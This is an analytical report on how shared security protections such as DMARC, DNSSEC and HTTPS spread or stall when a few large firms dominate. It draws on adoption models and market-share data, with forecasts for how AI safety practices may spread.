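# How safety practices spread or stall in industries led by a few providers: evidence from email and web security, and forecasts for AI

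## Shared protections, and industries led by a few firms

A few large firms serve most users of email, the web and artificial intelligence. In each industry, some safety practices mainly protect people other than the firm that pays for them, so any single firm has little reason to adopt them. How far such a practice spreads depends heavily on what the largest firms require, switch on for their customers or ignore. Researchers have measured this spread in email and web security for years. AI companies' safety practices are much newer, and the email and web record is one of the few guides to how AI practices may spread.

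A criminal can send a homeowner a forged invoice that appears to come from the email address of the plumber who has just fitted their boiler, but with new bank details. *Securing Email* (Clark, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) explains why this is easy. A message has an envelope, which tells mail servers where to deliver it, and a body with its own "From" line, which mail programs generally display. The original specifications of email include no check on the sender's address in either place, so the criminal can type in the plumber's address.

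Two parties could have stopped the message. The plumber could have published records that let receivers recognise genuine mail, and the homeowner's mail provider could have checked them. To publish the records, the plumber must track down every service that sends mail in the firm's name, such as the booking system or the accounting package, and accept that forgetting one may make real invoices vanish. If the forgery is blocked, the homeowner keeps the money without having done any of this work. The plumber's reputation benefits a little too, but the plumber may never learn that a forgery failed.

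Adopting a stricter email policy is a burden even for people who know what they are doing. Sean Kamath, who runs two mail servers for family, commented on Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, a 2026 analysis of email records. Kamath already struggles to get mail accepted by Google and Hotmail, fears that a stricter policy would make this worse, and has no time to process the reports that would show whether it would. Berezin replied that the stricter setting is safer than it feels and causes real problems only for mailing-list traffic.

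A shared protection is a safety practice whose benefit goes largely to people other than whoever adopts it, or grows as others adopt it. The baseline is the level of safety practice that a firm must meet to do business normally in its industry. A gatekeeper is a firm that can raise the baseline by itself, because others would lose users or customers if it refused to deal with them. For example, a mail provider that rejects unauthenticated messages is a gatekeeper if enough of the world's recipients have their mailboxes there.

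Adoption can also be formal or effective. Formal adoption means publishing a policy, record or document to state that a practice is in place. Effective adoption means applying the practice so that it blocks, limits or detects the harm it was made for. A small error can make formal adoption ineffective. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) points out that under the rules of DMARC, one of the standards described below, a domain with two DMARC records is treated as having none, so its owner gets no protection from them.

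### What the standards do, and who must act

HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol browsers use to load web pages. Without it, anyone on the path between a visitor and a website, such as the operator of a café's wireless network, can read or alter the page. The website's operator has to set up encryption on the server, and the browser has to support it. Visitors get most of the benefit without having to do anything.

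Encryption is of little use if the visitor is connected to an impostor, so browsers use certificates to check a site's identity. A certificate authority, usually a company, checks that an applicant controls a domain name and then signs a certificate, a small file that ties the name to a cryptographic key. Browsers carry a list of trusted authorities and accept a certificate only if it traces back to one of them. The site owner must obtain and renew the certificate, the authority must check applicants honestly, and the browser maker must decide which authorities belong on the list. An authority on the list can generally issue a certificate for any site, so one careless authority endangers sites that have never dealt with it.

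The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) is a public list of the servers allowed to send mail for a domain. The domain's owner publishes it in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. A receiving server looks up the list and checks whether it includes the address of the machine delivering the message. The check has two weaknesses. It applies to the sender on the envelope, which the recipient normally doesn't see, and it fails when someone forwards a message, because the forwarding server is not on the list.

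With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs selected parts of a message with a private key, and the receiver verifies the signature using the matching public key from DNS. A valid signature shows that the signing domain handled the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since. However, the signing domain does not have to match the domain in the "From" line, so a criminal can forge that line and still sign the message validly with their own domain.

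DMARC closes that gap by requiring SPF or DKIM to succeed for a domain that matches the visible "From" line. It also lets the domain owner ask receivers to take no action on a message that fails (the setting p=none), quarantine it, or reject it. Receivers can send the owner reports on what passed and failed. The owner must publish the record, find every legitimate sender and make sure its mail passes, and then tighten the policy. The receiver must run the check and follow the owner's policy. None of this stops a forger who registers a look-alike domain with one letter changed.

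DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS, the directory that browsers and mail servers use to find other machines. Without signatures, DNS answers carry no proof of origin, so an attacker who can forge one can send a browser or mail server to the wrong machine. The domain's owner or DNS host must sign the records, the registry that runs the ending (.com, for example) must publish a fingerprint of the owner's key, and the server that looks up names for the user, often the internet provider's, must verify the chain. If any of them fails to do so, the user has no protection. The email standards also rely on DNSSEC because mail servers get SPF lists and DKIM keys through DNS. Clark and colleagues note that DKIM's assurance assumes DNSSEC, but that in practice DNS records often lack it.

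### How few firms stand in the middle

Most of these protections work only if the other end supports them too, and the other end is increasingly one of a few companies. Berezin counts mail providers daily in the Tranco top million, a ranking of popular domains, by reading the DNS record that identifies the server receiving a domain's mail. On 18 July 2026, about 659,000 of the domains published such a record. Google received mail for 21.8% of them and Microsoft for 16.8%, a combined 38.6%. The next named provider, the filtering company Proofpoint, had 1.9%. The share of domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4%.

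Ruohonen (2020), in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery*, found that about 24% of mail-publishing domains pointed to Google or Microsoft in November 2019. Berezin compares this with the later figure and infers growth of roughly two percentage points a year. Ruohonen counted a domain if any of its mail records pointed to either company, whereas Berezin counts only the preferred record. Because Berezin's count is stricter, the true growth would be larger than the estimate. But Ruohonen's sample was also much broader, at about 2.1 million mail-publishing names, including subdomains, which could bias the comparison in either direction. It is safe to conclude that the share grew, but the yearly rate is approximate.

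Berezin's own series also switches lists of popular domains in 2022, having used Alexa's before then. The independent share may be smaller than 22.4%, because a company that uses a commercial filter under its own server name looks self-hosted from outside.

Browsers are even more concentrated. Chrome made 68.60% of human web requests in the third quarter of 2026, Safari 17.77% and Edge 6.93%, according to TechnologyChecker's *Chrome Market Share Q3 2026*, which uses data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites. Browsers from Google, Apple and Microsoft thus made about 93% of requests. Firefox, from the non-profit Mozilla, made 3.65% overall and twice that share on desktop computers, according to TechnologyChecker's *Firefox Market Share Q3 2026*. Website owners who don't meet Chrome's requirements can't reach a comparable audience through another browser.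 Google also has influence beyond Chrome, because Edge and many smaller browsers are built on the same open-source code.

### The layers of the AI industry

AI is a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, with no single middle layer. Each layer depends on the one beneath it.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* still put Nvidia's share at about three-fifths. Both figures are estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the group converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s by comparing their specified peak speeds, and that the high end of most of its sales ranges is about twice the low end.

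The firms that own the chips matter as much as the firm that designs them. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The cloud market as a whole is slightly less concentrated. Haranas (2026) reports in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Amazon had 26% of the $168 billion market in the third quarter, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Two AI developers that also buy cloud services, Anthropic and SpaceX (which now owns xAI), entered the top ten providers for the first time, with 2% and 3%.

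The best current figures for model developers come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Its report *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year on deploying AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 69% of that spending, up from 50% a year earlier, according to the Chinese business journalist 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. Where businesses pay to call a language model directly from their own software, Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Menlo Ventures' report draws on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, so its worldwide totals are extrapolations.

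Those positions change quickly. A year earlier, Google's share of that direct spending was 21% and Anthropic's was 40%. The email market took more than six years to shift by about as much as Anthropic's share grew in that one year. So a model developer that announces a requirement, unlike a mail provider, cannot count on being just as hard to avoid when the deadline comes.

At the application layer, EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives OpenAI's ChatGPT more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. In June, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported a share under half. A real rise of more than 30 points in three months is unlikely, and the two counts probably use different units or different sets of services. The usage data has other limits too. Southern's *Report Puts AI At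 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (2026) notes that the sessions study stopped comparing AI search with search engines because it could no longer do so reliably.

Google is the one company with a large position in nearly all of these markets: mailboxes, browsers, chips, cloud and models. To be a gatekeeper, a firm with a large share must also be able to refuse someone and have a reason to. Mail providers turn away messages every second because their users complain about spam. A cloud company that turned away an AI developer over its safety practices would lose one of its largest customers, quite possibly to a competitor.

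### Choosing what to count

An adoption rate depends heavily on whether it counts domains, messages or users. Suppose a country has 10,000 domains that send mail. Ten large senders account for 90% of the messages, and all ten enforce DMARC, as do a fifth of the others. Adoption is then 20% of domains but about 92% of messages, assuming the small senders all send equal amounts. It approaches 100% of users, because nearly everyone gets some protected mail. The share of messages is the better measure of how much ordinary mail a receiver can verify. The share of domains matters more for forgery, because a criminal can choose any of the four in five domains that don't enforce DMARC.

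The measured adoption rate also depends on which domains are counted. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* scanned a million popular domains and found 803,720 that receive mail, of which 53.8% had an SPF record. The mail-receiving domains with SPF records make up only 43% of the full million. Domains that receive no mail matter too, because forgers can still send messages in their names. At the time of the scan, office.com received no mail, but Microsoft's customers knew the name and would have trusted a message from it.

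The domains in "the top million" change from day to day. When Ruohonen merged the seven daily lists from one week in 2019, they contained about 2.7 million different domain names. An adoption curve drawn from such lists therefore partly reflects which domains joined or left the list. Tranco, the list that Berezin uses, also leans towards American and European domains.

Traffic shares give more weight to heavy users and busy sites. Cloudflare's *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* counts requests, so a person who loads a hundred pages counts a hundred times as much as someone who loads one. Its main figures also exclude pages opened inside other apps, which it describes as a huge chunk of the data. For HTTPS, if the busiest sites encrypt first, the encrypted share of page loads will be higher than the encrypted share of websites.

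When a protection requires two sides to act, neither side's adoption rate alone measures how much is protected. Suppose 10% of lookups concern domains signed with DNSSEC, and 30% of lookups pass through a server that verifies signatures. If the two are unrelated, DNSSEC protects 3% of lookups, though either of the larger figures could be reported as "adoption". DMARC also requires both sides to act, but the domain owner must ask for enforcement as well as publish a record. In Berezin's snapshot, fewer than half of the domains with a record ask for full enforcement.

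Measuring how widely an AI practice has spread involves the same choice of unit, but there are fewer agreed units to choose from. According to figures that 岳 reports, openly released models, which anyone can download and run, handled 19% of the text that American businesses processed with AI in September 2026 but drew 4% of the spending on models, because they cost about a fifth as much per unit of text. Chinese developers received 89% of the spending on open models. If the three leading American labs all adopt a practice, such as a frontier safety framework (a published plan for testing the most capable models for severe risks), coverage looks nearly complete by spending and much less complete by use, while a count of developers includes only three companies.

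## Why a protection stalls below a tipping point, and how a large firm changes that

An administrator who leaves a protection switched off may be deciding sensibly, even if everyone would be better off with it on everywhere. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) presents a simple model of that decision. The model shows why some protections never start to spread, and it can be used to roughly compare what governments and large firms can do about it.

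### The cost of going first

Each user i in the model faces a fixed cost of adopting, cᵢ. User i's benefit from adopting, bᵢ(A), depends on the set A of adopters, including user i, and never falls when more users adopt. Users decide independently, can see who has already adopted, and lose nothing by waiting. Each user therefore adopts only when bᵢ(A) exceeds cᵢ.

A group of n users will adopt voluntarily only if they can join in an order in which each user gains on joining. That is, bᵢ(Aᵢ) > cᵢ for every i from 1 to n, where Aᵢ is the set of the first i users to join. This condition is stricter than requiring the group as a whole to gain. If nobody gains by joining first, nobody adopts. Those who would gain most could in principle pay the others to join, but Ozment and Schechter doubt that this works in practice, because the gains are often spread over many people.

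To draw a curve, they assume that all users benefit equally and that only the share of adopters, x, matters. They also borrow a rule from the mathematicians Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly, under which each new member adds less to a network's value for its members than the one before. The benefit to each adopter is then

B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

and M is the benefit when everyone has adopted.

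Suppose M is 3 and adopting costs 1.5, in arbitrary units. Universal adoption would leave every user 1.5 better off, but the first adopter among a thousand users would get a benefit of only about 0.02. The benefit reaches 1.5 when x is (e^1.5 − 1)/(e^3 − 1), or about 18%. Adopters lose until adoption passes that tipping point, after which each remaining user gains by joining and adoption continues without outside pressure.

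Protections that check a sender's identity have a further drawback. When an unsigned message arrives in Alice's name, the receiver can't tell whether someone forged it or Alice simply doesn't sign her mail. A receiver who accepts such messages loses the benefit of checking, while one who rejects them is cut off from everyone who hasn't adopted. Suppose the loss from being cut off is 2(1 − x), which falls from 2 when nobody else has adopted to 0 when everyone has. The benefit must now be at least 1.5 + 2(1 − x), which raises the tipping point to about 54%.

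If Google and Microsoft switched their combined 38.6% of mail-receiving domains at once, each adopter's benefit would be 2.12. In the simple case, that exceeds the 1.5 needed for everyone else to follow. Google's 21.8% alone would also be enough, but Microsoft's 16.8% would fall just short. If adopters also had to refuse other people's mail, the benefit would have to exceed 2.73, and even the joint switch would not be enough.

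These numbers are only illustrative, and the shape of the benefit curve matters as much as the costs. Ozment and Schechter also describe Metcalfe's law, under which each new member adds the same amount to the benefit, so the curve is close to a straight line. With the same costs, the tipping points would be 50% and 70%, and the two firms would reach neither. The model therefore can't settle whether Google and Microsoft are big enough, but it does show how much the tipping point depends on whether adopters must refuse mail from everyone else.

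Receivers can avoid rejecting most legitimate unsigned mail if they can reliably look up which domains have adopted signing. They can then reject unsigned mail that claims to come from those domains and still accept it from others. A DMARC record set to p=reject gives them this information, but one set to p=none leaves them with the same choice as before.

### What mail administrators said

Hu, Peng and Wang (2017), in *Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols*, asked mail administrators why so few domains had adopted SPF, DKIM and DMARC. They contacted the administrators of 4,000 popular domains, and nine took part, two in interviews and seven by answering open questions in writing. Participants generally thought the standards lacked a critical mass of adopters. One felt that too few others had adopted them and concluded that "it's not worth for me to set it up". Two noted that domains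 faced no penalty for publishing no records.

Another explanation came from a university administrator who had no motive to publish an SPF record but very much wanted the people emailing the university's users to have one. The researchers' measurements fit this. Of the eight mail services they could examine, seven ran all three checks on incoming mail, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records. Most of these administrators ran the checks that protect their own users but didn't publish at least one of the records that protect users elsewhere.

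If administrators are waiting for a critical mass, adoption should take off once enough domains have published records, but if publishing mostly helps other people's users, adoption may never take off, however many domains publish. Hu and colleagues draw flat benefit and cost curves for domains that don't handle mail but that forgers can still impersonate. Because flat curves never cross, these domains have no tipping point, and only an outside incentive will get them to publish records.

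The administrators also described practical obstacles. Some had little control over their own DNS records. In large universities, departments bought email marketing tools without telling the central IT staff, who would have to find every tool before enforcing a strict policy. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, nine volunteers can't show how common these reasons are, but their answers suggest that "critical mass" covers several distinct problems.

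### Six ways past the tipping point

Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a stalled protection moving. Each changes a different part of the calculation.

| Intervention | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Penalises every non-adopter, which has the same effect as raising the benefit of adopting | None for DNSSEC, since the US government could not impose it abroad |
| Partial mandate | Does the same for some users, in the hope of lifting x past the tipping point | Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS |
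| Bundling | Adds the benefit of a second product | A proposed DNS record telling browsers that a site always uses HTTPS, which is only trustworthy with DNSSEC |
| Subnetwork adoption | Raises x through one organisation that can decide for all its members | Companies bought fax machines to connect their own offices |
| Coordination | Raises x by getting separate users to move together | An industry consortium for financial firms |
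| Subsidy | Lowers c | The US Department of Homeland Security paid for open-source DNSSEC software |

In the worked example with refusal costs, an adopter would still lose about 0.6 after Google and Microsoft switch together. A subsidy that cut the cost of adopting from 1.5 to 0.9 would close the gap, as would a penalty of 0.6 for staying out or a bundled product worth 0.6, and these measures differ mainly in who pays.

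These methods have had mixed results. SSH, which lets administrators control distant servers securely, spread easily because an organisation gets nearly all of the benefit from using it internally. IPsec, a standard for encrypting internet traffic, also suited internal use, and many organisations built private networks with it. But outsiders gained nothing from these networks, so IPsec spread little further. Adoption within a subnetwork only tips the wider population if outsiders gain something by connecting.

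The card companies' mandate got merchants and banks to use HTTPS, but most other sites did not follow. In 2006 there were fewer than 300,000 website certificates, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that HTTPS became widespread only after certificates became cheaper and easier to get, browsers started warning about unencrypted sites, and the US government required encryption on federal sites.

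Ozment and Schechter also predicted that a partial mandate, bundling and subsidies would together be enough to spread DNSSEC among those who would benefit from it, though they weren't sure how quickly. Twenty years later, Bucknall and colleagues put DNSSEC adoption below 10%. This doesn't refute the model, because it never specified how large a push DNSSEC needed. But that is also its main weakness as a guide to policy, because without measured costs and benefits, policymakers can't use it to work out in advance how much intervention is enough.

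### When someone else's neglect makes care less worthwhile

A firm may also hold back from adopting a protection because other firms can still expose it to the harm. The main example in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) is two airlines deciding whether to screen the bags they check in. Screening catches bombs in an airline's own bags, but the airline does not screen bags transferred from the other airline.

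Suppose an airline that doesn't screen for bombs has a 20% chance of loading one that destroys its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Losing a plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening is worth 200, because it removes a 20% risk of losing 1,000. If the other airline doesn't, screening is worth only 180, because one time in ten a transferred bomb would have destroyed the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if the other does. They can get stuck with neither screening, at an expected cost of 280 each, when both could be paying 185.

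In general, suppose a firm has a chance p of a loss from its own neglect and a chance q of one from the other firm's, and each loss is of size L. Two outcomes are then stable when protection costs between pL(1 − q) and pL: both firms protect themselves, or neither does.

The problem is worse in computer networks, because a virus can damage every machine it reaches, while a bomb explodes only once. With the same probabilities and loss, Kunreuther and Heal's formula implies that an owner would pay up to 200 to protect one computer if all the others were safe. That amount drops to about 77 if nine others are unprotected, and to about 1 if forty-nine are. Websites face a similar problem with careless certificate authorities. AI developers would face it too if a serious accident with one company's model led to restrictions on all of them.

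When one firm adopts a protection, it can sometimes lead the rest to adopt it too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives an example with three airlines. Screening bags would cost two of them 85 each, and the third is much more likely to pass a bomb on to another airline. Until the third screens, screening is worth at most 75 to either of the others, so neither does it. Once the third starts, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, and both follow. Adoption can also spread one airline at a time. If screening cost one of the two 95 instead, that airline would wait until the other had started, which would raise the value of screening to 100 for it.

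If each firm is equally likely to pass harm to any of the others, the smallest group that can tip everyone consists of the firms that create the most risk for others. Heal and Kunreuther (2007) add in *Modeling interdependent risks* that this group is also the cheapest to win over. These firms need not have the most customers. For example, a small certificate authority with poor checks may create more risk for others than a large, careful one.

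### Which adopters to recruit first

Some protections depend on who is connected to whom. The networks that make up the internet announce routes to each other using the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and the original protocol can't detect a false announcement. Proposed secure versions protect a route only if every network along it takes part.

*The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (Goldberg and Liu, 2018) models how technologies of this kind spread. In the model, a network adopts once doing so would place it in a connected group of adopters at least as large as its threshold. In a line of five networks that each have a threshold of three, recruiting the two at the ends brings in no others, because each one's neighbour would be in a group of only two. Recruiting any two adjacent networks brings in the other three, one after another.

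A regulator would want the smallest set of early adopters that brings in everyone else. Goldberg and Liu show that even getting close to the smallest set is computationally hard in general. Their algorithm finds a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the longest distance across the network, the number of different thresholds and the logarithm of the number of networks. The regulator also has to know the thresholds, which companies keep private, and many of the companies are in distant and possibly uncooperative countries.

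Gill, Schapira and Goldberg, in *Let the Market Drive Deployment* (2011), simulated the spread of secure BGP across a map of about 36,000 networks. They assumed that internet providers would adopt it to attract paying traffic, whether or not they cared about security. When adoption was cheap, five to ten early adopters were enough to bring in most of the other providers if they were well connected, but not if they were chosen at random. Bush (2011), writing on a mailing list for network operators, objected that the simulations assumed providers always prefer to route traffic through their customers. Some of the largest providers had done otherwise for decades.

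Two of the same researchers later studied how much protection partial adoption would provide. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira, 2013) found that securing the largest networks was almost useless against attacks, because most operators would still take an insecure route if it were shorter or cheaper. An attacker would only have to offer such a route. In a survey of 100 operators, just 10% would put security first when choosing a route, while 41% would put it behind both cost and length. The paper recommends starting with the next tier of providers instead. The firms best placed to persuade others to adopt a protection may therefore not be the ones whose own adoption would make it most effective.

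### What changes when one firm is very large

The simple adoption curve treats users as equals who decide one at a time, but in email a provider often decides for all its customers. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) measured support for encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. It found support on the incoming mail servers of 168,438 domains. Google ran the servers for about 87% of those domains, and fewer than 850 domains ran their own. Most of this adoption therefore came from one company's decision and didn't require a tipping point among domain owners. Microsoft, which served more than 100,000 domains in the sample, showed no support, so the two largest providers don't necessarily adopt a protection together, although the worked example assumes they do.

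A large firm can also penalize senders that don't authenticate their mail by rejecting it. When a gatekeeper such as Google does this, most of the harm falls on the senders, whereas a small mail server that does it mainly deprives its own users of mail they wanted. In the worked example, a penalty of more than 1.5 would make adoption worthwhile even for the first sender, so there would be no tipping point. Google and Yahoo imposed a penalty of this kind on bulk senders in 2024. Kunreuther and Heal had suggested something similar for airlines, which could publicly refuse transferred bags from any airline that didn't screen them.

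Costs also change over time. In the simple version of the example, lowering the cost from 1.5 to 1 lowers the tipping point from 18% to 9%. A protection stuck at 10% could then start to spread, even though nobody's view of its benefits had changed. But users who expect costs to fall have a reason to wait.

Passing a tipping point doesn't guarantee that a protection will last, because adopters can later turn it off. Trammell (2018) argues in *Optional Security Is Not An Option* that users will switch a protection off if it blocks legitimate activity much more often than it stops attacks. If one connection in 10,000 is an attack and one in 1,000 fails because of a configuration error, there are ten false alarms for every real one. The user usually can't fix the other party's error, but can turn off the check. In the simulations by Gill and colleagues, providers sometimes had a financial reason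 to turn secure routing off again.

Finally, a dominant firm may prefer the baseline to stay low. VeriSign ran the .com and .net registries, so no name under either ending could have full DNSSEC protection until VeriSign signed its own records. It also sold website certificates. Ozment and Schechter report an argument by the researchers Christof Fetzer and Trevor Jim that VeriSign had a reason to delay because DNSSEC could replace some of those certificates. Ozment and Schechter were not fully convinced, since basic certificates had already become a cheap commodity and VeriSign said its business was vouching for companies, which DNSSEC doesn't do.

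VeriSign eventually signed both registries' records, but according to Trammell, only about 1% of the names under .com, .net and .org had working DNSSEC signatures in 2016. Although VeriSign could have blocked DNSSEC for .com by refusing to take part, its participation did little to make domain owners adopt it.

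## HTTPS: how browser makers moved websites to encryption

For about two decades, most website owners lost nothing by ignoring HTTPS, just as domain owners lost nothing by ignoring DNSSEC. Then browser makers and others started to change that. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that, depending on the operating system, the share of Chrome's page loads that use HTTPS rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and has barely moved since.

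All major browsers had supported HTTPS for years (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail*, 2018), so a site that switched protected its visitors at once, even if no other site did. HTTPS therefore avoided the critical-mass problem that held back sender checks in email. However, site owners still bore the cost of switching, and some also depended on other companies. Browsers may block any part of an encrypted page that arrives unencrypted, so a newspaper couldn't easily switch until its advertising networks had.

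Chrome's curve counts page loads, so the percentages depend on how people browse. In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues give the example of two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and read the same nine unencrypted results. HTTPS accounts for 10% of page loads for the person who opens each result in a new tab, but 50% for the person who returns to the results page each time. In February 2017, the HTTPS share for American Chrome users on Windows was 63% counting only newly loaded pages, and 77% when moves within a page, such as opening a friend's profile on Facebook, were also counted.

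Differences of ten percentage points between studies may therefore mean little, but the long rise is too big to be a measurement artefact. *The State of https Adoption on the Web*, by Kerschbaumer, Braun and colleagues, also found it in Firefox, where HTTPS grew from under 30% of page loads in 2014 to over 80% at the end of 2024. The paper's historical series uses an older counting method that understates the true share.

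### Why most sites did without encryption before 2013

The browser company Netscape introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. The card companies' mandate pushed online merchants to use it, but a blog or a local newspaper had no such requirement and faced the same expense and work, which *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes. As late as 2015, the five largest certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. The owner also had to generate a key, prove control of the domain, sometimes wait days for the certificate, and then install it with obscure commands. Even when the certificate arrived immediately, administrators often took over an hour to install it.

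Website owners had to renew their certificates every year or so, and about 20% of trusted certificates expired before their owners renewed them. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates on HTTPS servers were set up correctly. About 13% were set up so badly that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

Browsers further weakened the incentive to adopt HTTPS by showing visitors a warning when a site's certificate had expired but only a neutral symbol when a site had no encryption. Google (2016) acknowledged that users did not read the absence of a "secure" icon as a warning. An owner who tried HTTPS and made a mistake could therefore look less trustworthy than one who had never tried it.

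Price wasn't the only obstacle to encryption. From 2011 a certificate authority called StartCom gave away certificates for non-commercial use, yet most page loads were still unencrypted in 2015. StartCom did, however, charge for cancelling a certificate. Many of its users discovered this in 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed exposed servers' private keys and sites had to replace their certificates quickly.

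### Five pressures, from 2013 to 2018

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed documents showing that intelligence agencies were collecting internet traffic in bulk. The disclosures made encryption more valuable to companies whose users now worried about surveillance. According to a study quoted in Schneier on Security's *Let's Encrypt Is Making Web Encryption Easier*, technology vendors, hosts and cloud providers widely deployed encryption to push back against surveillance.

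The timing only partly supports the idea that the June 2013 disclosures sped up the move to HTTPS. Felt and colleagues give three examples of large sites that switched to HTTPS by default, and two of them, Gmail (2010) and Twitter (2012), did so before the disclosures. The Chrome and Firefox curves in these studies start in 2014 or later, so they can't show whether growth sped up after June 2013.

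In August 2014 Google announced that its search engine would rank encrypted pages slightly higher. This gave site owners who depend on search traffic a commercial reason to switch, though Google called the signal "very lightweight". Kerschbaumer and colleagues say only that the change "presumably" helped. Google applied it to every site at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. It made HTTPS cheaper and easier to adopt by offering free certificates that a program on the owner's server can obtain, install and renew automatically. The program requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt replies with a challenge, such as placing a particular file on the site. Meeting the challenge proves that the program controls the domain, and Let's Encrypt then issues the certificate. Certificates last only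 90 days, which encourages owners to automate renewal.

In terms of Ozment and Schechter's model, Let's Encrypt lowered c, the cost of adopting, and direct evidence shows that it reached new sites. J.C. Jones, a Mozilla engineer who had helped design the service, calculated that 90.4% of the domains using it had never had a trusted certificate before. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2016) cites that figure but found that only about half of the domains were using their certificates, so the rest had adopted HTTPS formally but not effectively. Without Let's Encrypt, some of the new adopters might also have bought a certificate elsewhere later.

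By 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued more than half of all valid certificates, but it ranked fourth by number of connections from people using Firefox's test version. Its customers were mostly smaller sites, so it probably contributed less to the growth in encrypted page loads in Chrome than its certificate count suggests.

Browser makers also began to reserve features for encrypted pages. In April 2016, Chrome stopped letting unencrypted pages ask for a visitor's location. Service workers, which let a site work offline, also required HTTPS. Felt and colleagues credit the growth of HTTPS among top sites to public demand and the wish to use such features. Their judgement is informed, since several of them worked on the browsers concerned, but they didn't compare sites that wanted the features with sites that didn't. The restrictions would have put no pressure on sites that didn't need these features,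 such as a plumber's page listing a phone number and opening hours.

In September 2016, Google announced that Chrome would label unencrypted pages "Not secure". Just over half of Chrome's desktop page loads used HTTPS at the time. Google planned to introduce the labels gradually because users stop noticing warnings that appear too often. From January 2017, Chrome labelled unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and Firefox introduced similar warnings. Chrome extended the label later that year to unencrypted pages on which the user typed anything, and in July 2018 to every unencrypted page.

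The labels pressured site owners through their visitors. According to TechRadar's *Google Chrome is now marking all HTTP sites as 'not secure'*, the labels were mostly meant for the people who build sites. Emily Schechter, a product manager for Chrome, said in a post quoted by Digital Guardian that the label also "motivates the site's owner".

*The Downsides of Google's Chrome Security Push* (2016) argued that the labels would confuse and even panic non-technical users, and that moving every site to HTTPS was "both impractical and unnecessary". The claim that it was impractical held up poorly, since nearly all Chrome page loads used HTTPS four years later. Adoption figures don't show whether the labels frightened people needlessly.

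The labels don't appear to have sped up adoption. According to figures reproduced in Changelog's *Let's Encrypt*, HTTPS accounted for 58% of page loads worldwide in June 2017 and 81% about two and a half years later, a rise of roughly nine points a year. Felt and colleagues had measured growth of more than ten points on desktop during 2016, before the first label appeared. But the sites still without HTTPS by 2018 were probably harder to move, so growth might have slowed sharply without the labels. Some owners may also have switched in 2016 because Google had already announced the labels.

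### What the measurements can and cannot separate

The five pressures overlapped, and each applied to most of the web at once. Kerschbaumer and colleagues list most of them and conclude that HTTPS use doubled between 2016 and 2019, "whatever combination" was responsible. Most of the studies come from organisations that ran the measures, including Google, Mozilla and Let's Encrypt.

A browser maker can't easily run an experiment to test whether its warnings lead site owners to adopt HTTPS. It can show a new warning to a random 1% of its users and see how they react, but site owners respond to what their visitors in general see. To measure the effect on owners, Google would have had to show the warning on only a random half of unencrypted sites, which would have misled visitors to the other half about their safety.

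Comparing different kinds of site gives some indirect evidence. Felt and colleagues measured 100 of the most popular sites and a list of about a million. They recorded both whether HTTPS worked on a site and whether the site sent visitors to it by default.

| Sites | Early 2016 | February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 100, HTTPS works | 39% | 54% |
| Top 100, HTTPS by default | 24% | 44% |
| Top million, HTTPS works | 30% | 40% |
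| Top million, HTTPS by default | 5% | 10% |

Among the top million sites, only a quarter of those that supported HTTPS in 2017 used it by default. On the others, a visitor who followed an old link or typed the address without "https" usually got the unencrypted version. Default use was much more common among the top 100, which fits the idea that popular sites responded to pressures that smaller ones hardly noticed. Felt and colleagues credit the growth among smaller sites to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that added support for HTTPS.

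Mirian and colleagues used an August 2017 scan of a million sites to look for characteristics associated with HTTPS. About 60% of the top 10,000 sites supported it, compared with 45% of the rest. Adoption was linked to the cost of a certificate and to the choice of hosting company, particularly where the host installed certificates for its customers. A site's age was little help in predicting adoption, so the rise can't have come mainly from new, encrypted sites replacing old ones.

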